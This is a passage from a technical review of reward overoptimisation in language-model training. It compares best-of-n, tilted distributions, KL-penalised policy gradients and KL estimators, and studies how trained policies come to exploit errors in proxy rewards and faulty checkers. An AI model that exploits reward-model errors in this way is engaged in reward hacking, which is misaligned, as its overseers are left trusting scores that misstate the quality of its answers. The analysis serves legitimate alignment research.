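In this example, tilting reaches its highest gold reward at 2.8 nats, and reducing β further lowers it. Without the bad response, the same divergence would give a gold reward of 2.4, slightly better than best-of-43. Tilting multiplies the probability of the bad response by about 55 million, compared with 43 for best-of-43, because the tilting weight grows exponentially with the error.

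Best-of-n is a maximiser, so this result counts against the argument that sampling is safer than maximising. Structure search is also an optimiser, but its relaxation step can move a candidate into a narrow hole in the learned potential. Best-of-n has no such step, so it can return a rare bad response only if the reference policy generates it. The low probability of such a response protects best-of-n, just as the small volume of a hole protects a molecular simulation.

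Rank selection does worse than tilting when the errors are small but common. Suppose 90% of responses are good and have a proxy reward of 1.00, and the other 10% are bad and have a proxy reward of 1.01. Best-of-43 returns a bad response 98.9% of the time, because it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 10. Tilting at β = 0.5 raises the share of bad responses from 10% to just 10.2%, because it barely moves the policy. A β small enough to move the policy as far as best-of-43 does would favour the bad responses just as strongly.

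### Convergence to a bad target

A fixed temperature does not guarantee that more computation is harmless. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, only B has a gold reward of 1, as before. The table shows the average gold reward for best-of-n, soft best-of-n (which picks one of n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β)) and the last response of a chain that follows QAlign's rule. Each response is a single token, so every step of the chain replaces the whole response.

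| Responses drawn | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n, β = 0.25 | Chain, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods overoptimise. With ten draws, they usually find B but miss C, the overrated response that makes up 1% of the reference policy's output. With more draws, they also find C. At the fixed temperature, gold reward then levels off at 0.34, the value for the tilted distribution, instead of falling to zero as it does under best-of-n. At β = 1, gold reward under the chain rises to about 0.5 and stays there. A fixed β limits how far extra computation can move the policy, but gold reward may start to fall before the policy reaches that limit.

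Hsu and colleagues observed this kind of decline with real models. They drew up to 1,024 responses per prompt on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions. As n grew, the proxy reward of both best-of-n and soft best-of-n kept rising, while their gold reward eventually fell. This shows that sampling at a fixed temperature can overoptimise. It is more direct evidence on temperature than the QAlign results because neither method votes.

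Soft best-of-n never drifts further from the reference policy than the tilted distribution does. Phan and colleagues study an entropy-based estimate of its divergence that requires only the reward scores. Averaged over all possible batches, this estimate is at least as large as the actual divergence, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. But an estimate from a few batches will be too low if none of them contains a rare response that carries much of the weight.

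The same gap in the samples can make a long chain look stable. At β = 0.4, the tilted distribution returns the one bad response 76% of the time, but a chain of 4,096 complete rewrites has only about a 4-in-a-million chance of finding it. A chain that misses it would improve steadily and show no sign of overoptimisation, just as a short molecular simulation can miss a hole that dominates at equilibrium. Partial rewrites could find the response sooner if common responses begin with the same words. So although QAlign's results do not decline up to 4,096 samples, the tilted distribution itself may still contain such errors.

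### Choosing the temperature and the shape of the weights

Several methods try to match the selection rule to the errors. The one from Hsu and colleagues gives a response with reward r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight

( 1 + (α − 1) · r/β )^( 1/(α − 1) )

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of the tilted distribution. At α = 2, it is linear in the reward, as under a chi-squared penalty. With β = 0.1, the exponential weight makes a response with the maximum reward about 22,000 times as likely as a zero-reward response that was equally likely before weighting, while the linear weight makes it 11 times as likely.

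The method sets α separately for each prompt. If many responses score close to the maximum, α moves towards 2, and if high scores are rare, it moves towards 1. In the tests described above, gold reward under this rule did not decline as n grew to 1,024, and it peaked higher than under the linear rule. The estimate that determines α is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses. It also depends only on proxy rewards, so a rare high score affects it in the same way whether the response is excellent or the score is an error. In the example with one bad response, high scores are rare, so the rule would move towards exponential weights, which do the most harm there.

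Gold labels can provide that missing information. Wang and colleagues raise the reference probability to a power, multiply it by the exponential of the weighted reward, and fit the power and the reward weight to 200 examples with known answers. They tested this method on multiple-choice science questions about images, using artificial proxy rewards that were wrong at a chosen rate. Each answer was a single letter, so they could calculate the resulting distribution exactly, without a chain or a large batch.

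The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely one. With an accurate proxy, the fit put almost all the weight on the reward. As the proxy got worse, the weight shifted towards the model, so accuracy fell only to roughly the model's own level. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, which is close to guessing, the answer it scored highest was more likely to be wrong. The best weight on the reward was then negative, so no positive temperature could have made use of the proxy.

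A second test suggests that a well-calibrated score can matter more than sampling. Wang and colleagues combined the likelihoods that four small language models assigned to answers to school mathematics problems. They used each model separately to write up to 200 candidate solutions. The table shows average percentage accuracy. Best-of-n used whichever uncalibrated score worked best.

| Model writing the solutions | Single response | Best-of-n | Sampling by calibrated score | Highest calibrated score |
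|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Sampling by the calibrated score beat best-of-n by at most about one point and did slightly worse with the strongest model. Picking the solution with the highest calibrated score beat sampling in all four cases, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The models were small and the batches never exceeded 200 solutions, so the test does not show whether this lead would hold with thousands of candidates.

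## Does policy-gradient training reach the Boltzmann optimum?

The methods in the previous section keep the language model's weights fixed. Most developers train the model instead, and the tilted distribution describes the trained model only if training reaches that distribution.

### The path of an idealised learner

Consider a policy that answers a single prompt, can represent any distribution over responses, and learns from exact averages instead of samples. It follows the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step raises the objective as fast as possible for a given change in the network's weights. A natural gradient step does so for a given change in the policy's probabilities, so the result does not depend on how the network is built. The probability of each response then changes at the rate

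rate of change of log π(y) = R(y) − ⟨R⟩

R(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the current policy. R(y) is the reward of a response minus its own share of the penalty.

Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes the average. Let D be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of response 1 over response 2. Then

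rate of change of D = (r₁ − r₂) − β · D

D starts at zero, grows at first by the difference in reward per unit of time, and levels off at (r₁ − r₂)/β. The solution is

D = a(t) · (r₁ − r₂)

a(t) = ( 1 − exp(−βt) ) / β

Because this holds for every pair of responses, the whole policy at time t is

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( a(t) · r(y) ) / Z_t

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, reach the same formula by solving the equation for log π directly. They also show that, with many prompts, the natural gradient moves each prompt's policy at a speed that does not depend on how common the prompt is.

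Throughout training, the idealised policy is an exact tilted distribution with 1/a(t) in place of β. It is therefore always at equilibrium at some temperature, which is usually not true of a molecular simulation that has not run long enough. Training lowers this temperature from infinity, where the policy equals the reference policy, to β. With no penalty, a(t) = t and the temperature keeps falling towards zero.

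The three-response example shows how this affects gold reward. As before, only B has a gold reward of 1, and the proxy reward for C is too high.

| Training time | Equivalent β, penalty of 0.25 | Gold reward | Equivalent β, no penalty | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.29 | Infinite | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
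| 12 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

At time 4, the unpenalised run has exactly the policy that the penalised run converges to. In general, stopping an unpenalised run at t = 1/β gives the same policy as running a penalised one to convergence. The penalty and the stopping time both choose a point on the same path, so neither can give a better gold reward than the other at a given KL. The penalised run does best at about time 3, well before it converges, so falling short of the optimum can also be an advantage.

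Convergence is slow when β is small. The tilt a(t) reaches 63% of its final value at t = 1/β and 95% at t = 3/β. In one unit of time, an unpenalised run multiplies the odds between two responses one point apart by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.001, a run takes about 3,000 such units to come within 5% of the final tilt. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) proves that, for a wider class of problems, the distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially at any rate below the penalty coefficient.

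### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation, and one part of their experiment tested whether the KL penalty acts like early stopping. Their policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had first been trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. In each pair of responses, the gold reward model always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs.

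They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple curves fitted well. With p and q as fitted constants, they are

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (p − q · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (p − q · log d)

The first term gives the early square-root growth and the second gives the later decline. Best-of-n peaks at d = p/(2q) and reinforcement learning at d = exp(p/q − 1). The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n form was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and still held when tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

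Larger proxy models had a smaller q, so gold reward peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Under reinforcement learning, p hardly changed between proxies of 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

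Two of the findings agree with the idealised learner. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, as it does for Gaussian rewards when a(t) = t, since KL is then σ²t²/2. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping it early would have.

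The penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same KL, whereas on the ideal path proxy reward, like gold reward, would depend only on KL. The two kinds of run therefore reached different policies. Their gold rewards were about the same, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The unpenalised policies also cannot have been tilted distributions, because a tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL.

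The first author, answering readers online as leogao, guessed that the difference arose because penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something odd happens in those extra steps. He had not measured the distance between early-stopped and penalised policies, which would have tested the equivalence directly. He was also less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to the training settings. According to the paper, PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the growth of KL, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for unknown reasons.

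A larger discrepancy is that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. Ideally, it would need slightly less. With Gaussian rewards, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations with a KL of 5.9 nats, while exact tilting would achieve the same gain with 5.3.

An exact identity shows what the extra KL means. Take any policy, and find the tilted distribution that has the same average proxy reward. Then

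KL(policy, reference) = KL(tilted, reference) + KL(policy, tilted)

This holds because log(tilted/reference) depends on a response only through its reward, so it has the same average under both distributions. If a policy is 20 nats from the reference but has only the average reward of a 5-nat tilt, it is 15 nats from that tilted distribution. Gao and colleagues likewise note that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, and conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. The two methods' gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward.

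### How far below the frontier?

The 2022 experiment included no estimate of the highest possible proxy reward at each KL. In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this frontier for two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B, a small open model already fine-tuned on the task, summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size scored the summaries. In the second, Zephyr-7B answered prompts written to draw out harmful replies, and a reward model trained on safety judgements scored the answers.

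For each prompt, the study drew 10,000 responses from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β) for values of β between 0.01 and 10. Each β gives a KL and a reward gain, which together make one point on the frontier. The study compared this frontier with best-of-n for n up to 10,000 and with saved checkpoints from two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO (which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt). Both algorithms are sensitive to their settings, so the study tried many settings and plotted each algorithm's best run.

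Best-of-n lay on or near the frontier at every KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every KL tested and achieved only a fraction of the reward gain.

This is stronger evidence than a low final reward would be, because a run that only stopped too early would lie on the frontier, at a higher equivalent β. A policy below the frontier is not a tilted distribution at any β, so too few training steps alone cannot explain it. By the identity above, its horizontal distance from the frontier equals its divergence from the tilted distribution with the same reward. In real training, gradient noise, the use of ordinary gradients, and weights shared across prompts can each push the policy off the ideal path.

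The frontier is estimated from 10,000 samples, which miss the rarest high-scoring responses. The true frontier would therefore be higher, and PPO and GRPO would fall further short of it. Both tasks used models that are small by 2026 standards. The measurement covers only the reward that training optimised, so it does not show whether the policies below the frontier exploited more or fewer errors in that reward than tilted policies would have.

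The gap limits how far results about exact tilting apply to trained models. Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same results under tilting as under best-of-n, but they treat tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning and leave tests with trained policies to future work. If much of a trained policy's KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward, a KL budget chosen for exact tilting would stop training too soon.

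### A test for equilibrium

Comparing individual responses is a more direct test than the frontier, which compares averages. As shown earlier, R(y), the reward minus β · log(π/π_ref), is the same at the optimum for every response to a prompt. If two responses to the same prompt have different values, the policy has not reached the optimum. Developers can calculate R(y) for any response whose probability they can read from both the policy and the reference model.

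The differences also show what kind of shortfall it is. On the ideal path,

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = exp(−βt) · (r₁ − r₂)

so the differences between responses shrink in proportion as training goes on. A plot of log(π/π_ref) against reward, for many responses to one prompt, would be a straight line with slope 1/β at the optimum. If the run stopped early on the ideal path, the line would still be straight but less steep. Scatter around the line means that the policy is not a Boltzmann distribution at any temperature. Song and Zhu's two small tasks, described earlier, showed both a weaker tilt than the nominal β implies and some scatter.

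Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, published in October, turn the test into a training method. For a group of responses to the same prompt, their loss is

gap = β · log( average of exp(R/β) ) − average of R

which is zero only if all the responses have the same R. If the group comes from the current policy and is large enough, the first term is β · log Z and the second is the training objective J, so the gap equals β · KL(π, π*), the exact shortfall from the optimum. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, it is 0.65 for the reference policy.

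The gap measured from a small group is too low on average, because a small group tends to miss rare responses. In the earlier example with one bad response in a billion, a group of eight would almost never include the bad response, so the policy could pass the test while that response was still far from its equilibrium share.

The condition must hold for every response, whichever model wrote it, so the method can learn from responses that an older version of the policy generated without correcting for their age. Zhang and Zhang tested this on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. When they let the responses become up to 128 updates old, the method's average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%, while GRPO's fell from 42.6% to 39.0%.

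Their experiments also bear on whether training reaches its optimum. They set β to 0.01 and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 160 updates. If every stage reached its optimum, the stages would add up to a single tilt, as with Song and Zhu's training rounds. Over 8,000 updates there are 50 stages, so this tilt would have a β of 0.01/50, or 0.0002. The table gives average accuracy with and without these refreshes. AGRO is an earlier method that minimises the variance of R.

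| Method | Fixed reference | Refresh every 320 updates | Refresh every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Zhang and Zhang's method | 33.0% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

At the exact optimum, refreshing the reference could have added almost nothing. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so even with a fixed reference, a β of 0.01 would multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰. The trained model would almost never fail a training problem that the reference model could solve even once in a million attempts. The benchmarks use new problems, so their scores alone are not enough to conclude that training fell short. But the method trained only on groups that mixed right and wrong answers, which would hardly exist at the optimum, and it kept finding them for thousands of updates.

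A comparison on summarisation also suggests that training does not reach the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried two schedules that have the same optimum at every stage, provided the earlier stages converge. One resets the reference policy to the current policy after each stage. The other keeps the original reference and divides β by the stage number. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference. Two schedules with the same optimum can give different results only if training does not reach it. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, which a smaller β does not do.

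### Estimating the KL penalty

One cause of the shortfall lies in how training programs calculate the penalty. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from the tokens that the policy has written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. If ρ is the probability of a token under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy, they are

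K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the policy writes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the reference policy writes "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60%. K1 is 0.69 for "yes" and −1.10 for "no", while K3 is 0.19 for "yes" and 0.90 for "no". Both average 0.33 nats over the policy's samples, which is the correct KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less.

Even a correct estimate of the divergence can give a wrong gradient, depending on where the program uses it. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues worked out the average gradient for each combination of estimator and placement, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics.

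| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss contributes nothing to the gradient on average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so the changes in them cancel. A large β therefore adds noise without imposing a penalty.

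K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. Its average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), at each token. That penalty has a different optimum. If each response is a single token, setting the gain from moving a little probability to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · β / (λ − r(y))

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is not a Boltzmann distribution, and it protects less against rare overrated responses. In the three-response example, the overrated response C makes up 37% of the output at β = 1, compared with 4.7% under the usual penalty, and 84% instead of 64% at β = 0.25. The reversed divergence charges heavily for dropping common responses but very little for making a rare one common. In longer responses the penalty acts token by token, so these figures do not carry over exactly.

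In the experiments, K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions not used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the improvements were 16% and 4%. The reward was an exact check against known answers, so these results provide no evidence about errors in a learned proxy.

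Large training runs often use responses generated by an older version of the policy. In that case, none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. The two stable combinations still helped, while training without any penalty was unstable.

### Short runs and weak penalties

Even a correct penalty does little in a short run. When t is much smaller than 1/β, a(t) is close to t whatever β is. At t = 0.1/β, the penalty has reduced the tilt by only 5%. The reward gain can be used to estimate roughly how far a run has progressed. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 3 corresponds to an equivalent β of 0.33. With β set to 0.01, the run would have covered 3% of the way to the final tilt.

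There is some evidence that training stops short of the optimum in practice. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained models on summarisation and dialogue with PPO and with a new method, across a range of penalty coefficients β. The two methods finished with similar reward-model scores, and the paper attributes most of the variation in final scores to training noise. If β really made so little difference, the runs probably had not reached their optima, because a smaller β should give a clearly higher score there.

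When β is small, closing the gap also raises the objective very little. The shortfall in the objective is β · KL(π, π*), so at β = 0.001, a policy 20 nats from the optimum falls short by only 0.02 points of reward. The noise of sampled responses easily hides differences that small. The network's limited capacity also matters more when β is small, because the objective barely penalises the resulting divergence. If the tilted distribution divides its probability equally between two kinds of answer and the network can learn to give only one, the divergence is log 2, which lowers the objective by just 0.007 points at β = 0.01.

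Accounts differ on how common training without a KL penalty is now. Lambert reports that many set-ups for reasoning models switch it off, while Shah and colleagues call KL regularisation ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. Both describe practice in general terms and give no counts. Recent experiments that keep the penalty often make it weak. Zhang and Zhang use a coefficient of 0.01 by default, and Shah and colleagues use 0.005 in their runs with older responses. A published coefficient may not describe the penalty that acted on the policy, because K1 in the loss amounts to no penalty and K3 in the loss penalises a different divergence.

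## How does the training path change which errors are exploited?

When the penalty is weak or the run is short, the final policy depends on the path training took as well as on its target. The result of a short molecular simulation also depends on its path, but the two methods take steps by different rules, so they tend to encounter different errors.

### Balanced moves and one-way updates

A thermostatted simulation moves one arrangement of atoms through a potential that never changes. At equilibrium, the moves between any two states balance. In the four-state example at 300 K, state A holds 70.7% of the probability and state B 22.3%. The Monte Carlo acceptance rule accepts every proposed move from B to A, but only 31.5% of proposed moves from A to B. Multiplying 70.7% by 31.5% gives 22.3%, so equal numbers of moves go each way. Visiting B changes neither the potential nor the acceptance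 rule.

A policy gradient step changes a network's weights, which changes the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. Training uses only responses sampled from the policy, so when a step makes an overrated response more likely, that response is sampled and reinforced more often. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, counteracts this.

Physicists measure how irreversible a process is by its entropy production, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a path's probability to that of the reversed path. At equilibrium it is zero. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, extend the idea to the training of neural networks. The standard measure doesn't work there because the reverse of a training step often has zero probability. They therefore add artificial noise to each step and keep the leading term as the noise shrinks to zero.

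A simpler test gives the same answer for small steps. Take one step downhill, then one step back uphill using the slope at the new position, and see by how much you miss the starting point. On the loss θ²/2, a step of size 0.1 from θ = 1 leads to 0.9. The slope there is 0.9, so the return step ends at 0.99. The mismatch means that training with step size η really follows, to leading order, the slope of

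loss + (η/4) · (length of the gradient)²

and so prefers regions where its own updates are small.

This result carries over to reinforcement learning if the average update is the gradient of some function of the weights. Exact policy gradients meet this condition because they are gradients of the average reward. Clipped updates and updates on old responses may not meet it. The extra term depends only on the length of the gradient, not on whether the proxy reward is accurate in a given region.

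In reinforcement learning, the penalty coefficient β is a temperature of the target distribution, but no known quantity is a temperature for the training path, so temperature is only an analogy there. Ziyin and colleagues warn against treating the learning rate η as a temperature, because it scales both the downhill motion and the fluctuations, whereas kT in a Langevin simulation scales only the random kicks. When they trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, a fivefold higher learning rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a simple linear model a higher rate made them fluctuate more, as a higher temperature would.

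### Two equally rewarded responses

The path already matters when two responses have the same reward. Suppose that a policy answers one prompt and that each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, z(y), with π(y) proportional to exp(z(y)). Raising z(y) by a small amount raises π(y) by π(y) · (1 − π(y)) times that amount, and lowers every other probability π(y′) by π(y) · π(y′) times it. If J is the average reward, adding up the effects gives

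slope of J with respect to z(y) = π(y) · ( r(y) − J )

An ordinary gradient step moves each logit in proportion to this slope. Without a penalty, the log odds of two responses then change at the rate

π(y₁) · ( r(y₁) − J ) − π(y₂) · ( r(y₂) − J )

and if both have the same reward r, this becomes

( π(y₁) − π(y₂) ) · ( r − J )

Suppose two responses share the highest reward, r. As long as some other responses score lower, r is above the policy's expected reward, J. The ordinary policy gradient for a softmax policy then raises the logit of each of the two responses in proportion to π(y)(r − J), so the likelier one becomes more likely relative to the other. The tilted distribution keeps the odds between them unchanged from the starting policy, and so does the natural gradient, because its logit updates lack the factor π(y).

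Suppose a checker accepts two responses, which the reference policy produces 30% and 10% of the time, and rejects everything else. The table treats the rejected responses as a single response.

| Share of responses accepted | Tilted distribution | Odds | Ordinary gradient | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% and 10% | 3 to 1 | 30% and 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 60% | 45% and 15% | 3 to 1 | 48% and 12% | 3.9 to 1 |
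| 90% | 67.5% and 22.5% | 3 to 1 | 80% and 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 74% and 25% | 3 to 1 | 95% and 4% | 24 to 1 |

If the checker mistakenly accepts the rarer response, ordinary training reduces wrong answers from 25% of accepted responses to 4%, while at equilibrium they stay at 25%. If the likelier response is the wrong one, ordinary training raises the share of wrong answers from 75% to 96%. The training path therefore favours common errors over rare ones, even when the checker treats them alike.

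Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and conclude that, whatever the optimisation algorithm, the odds grow exponentially and collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. This conclusion is too strong, because the gap between r and J closes as training succeeds, which slows the growth. In the example, acceptance reaches 90% after about 9 units of training time and 99% only after about 59, and the odds only triple in between. The algorithm also matters, since the natural gradient preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards their reference values.

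An older forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, suggests that the update rule itself causes collapse. It considers a model that gets a reward of 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Ordinary updates raise the logit for "wedding" without limit. The post proposes comparing each reward with the predicted value of the action taken, not with the average over all actions. In the simplest case, each logit then rises by the reward and stops, which gives the tilted distribution at β = 1. A small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma kept varying its play under this rule, but its results differed between runs and may have been drifting towards random play. One commenter blamed the collapse on poor exploration instead.

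### Two causes of lost diversity

Trained models often lose variety, and the target and the path can each cause this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to the target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of the 2025 paper. When β is small and rewards vary, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, so even an algorithm that reached it exactly would collapse.

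One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the training path adds to this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. They present this as a consequence of the objective, but at the optimum the lead of 1 over 2 would not have grown. If any run settled on 2, the objective would explain it even less, because 1 would still be more likely than 2 at the optimum.

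Training with a very small penalty ends at a different policy from training with none. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model a policy that first picks a solution strategy and then carries it out. If training converges at a fixed β and β then shrinks towards zero, the policy keeps the base model's preferences among the strategies that survive. With β exactly zero, it collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A finite run may not show the difference, because at β = 0.001 the pull back towards the reference odds takes thousands of units of training time to act, while the drift in the table takes only tens.

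Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses per question from each model on 240 questions, and used a language model to group the responses by solution strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This comparison does not separate the two causes.

Other work follows the loss of variety update by update. The entropy H of the next token is −∑ p · log p. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), raising the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount ε changes the entropy by

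−ε · p · ( H + log p )

Rewarding a token therefore lowers the entropy H if the token's probability p is above exp(−H) and raises it if p is below. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, H is 0.80 and exp(−H) is 0.45, so rewarding the first token lowers the entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it.

A full policy gradient step also moves the logits of the tokens that the model did not pick. For a step of effective size α, rewarding the first token changes the entropy by −0.14α, the second by +0.33α and the third by +0.32α. The model picks the first token 70% of the time, and the average change over its picks is exactly zero. To first order, updates therefore reduce entropy only when more likely tokens tend to earn higher rewards.

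Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the same formula and argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse, because the policy picks likely tokens more often. This argument needs qualifying, because the rarer picks have larger effects, which bring the average effect to zero. In their experiments, training only on updates that raise entropy kept the model varied but weakened its reward. Training only on updates that lower entropy improved reward early on, but then variety collapsed, so much of the early improvement came from updates that narrowed the policy.

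Methods for preserving variety can change which errors remain after training. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples, so that the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward. On a grid with four equally good targets, ordinary GRPO went to only one, while the modified version covered all four. But with a faulty checker, this rule would give every accepted answer an equal share, whether right or wrong. In the example with 30% correct and 10% wrong answers, the wrong ones would rise from 25% to 50% of accepted responses. They would reach 50% even if they started at one in a million, provided the policy ever sampled them.

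GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model, with and without their change to the reward, which makes all high-scoring responses equally likely at the optimum. The change slightly lowered the score on the reward model used in training, from 15.6 to 15.4, but raised the score on a different reward model from 1.28 to 1.45. This could mean that the trained model exploited the first reward model's errors less, although the two scores on the second reward model each have a standard error of about 0.1.

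### Wrong answers that many prompts share

The discussion so far has assumed a separate policy for each prompt. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly.

The experiment used 64 multiplication prompts, with both factors between 2 and 9, and allowed 100 possible answers, "00" to "99". The policy was a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. The number of prompts that shared the same wrong answer varied from one to all 64, but the total number of errors in the checker stayed the same.

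Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of right answers, random answers and a few examples of the accepted wrong answers. The model was then right 44.1% of the time. On average across prompts, 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on the wrong one. Right and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward, so at equilibrium this share would stay at 12.8% for every β.

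They then trained without a penalty for 400 steps, using exact gradients and ten random seeds. When only one prompt accepted a given wrong answer, the wrong-answer share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 0.974. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the average wrong-answer share was 0.160 and accuracy was 0.840. Equilibrium predicts neither the fall nor the dependence on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer.

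The explanation is a tug-of-war between prompts. Call the shared wrong answer h, and let V be the share of responses that the checker accepts. On a prompt that accepts h, the answer scores 1 − V above average, so training pushes it up. On a prompt that rejects h, it scores V below average, so training pushes it down. The strength of each push is proportional to how often the model gives h on that prompt. If the prompts affect each other equally, the total push on h is proportional to

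(probability of h, summed over accepting prompts) · (1 − V) − (probability of h, summed over rejecting prompts) · V

Suppose the model gives h 2% of the time on every prompt, and h is accepted on 48 of the 64 prompts. At V = 0.5 the upward push is 0.48 and the downward push is 0.16, so h becomes more common. At V = 0.9 the pushes are 0.096 and 0.288, so h becomes rarer. A shared error can therefore become more common early in training and rarer later, as the model learns to give other accepted answers. If h is accepted on every prompt, there is no downward push.

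The formula includes only one channel of influence and assumes the same V on every prompt. Li and colleagues compared a version that used the measured influences with the exact effect of other prompts on the odds of wrong to right answers. The two had the same sign in 93% of averages over a condition and training step, but in only 70% of individual cases. The influences that the formula omits were about as large as the one it includes.

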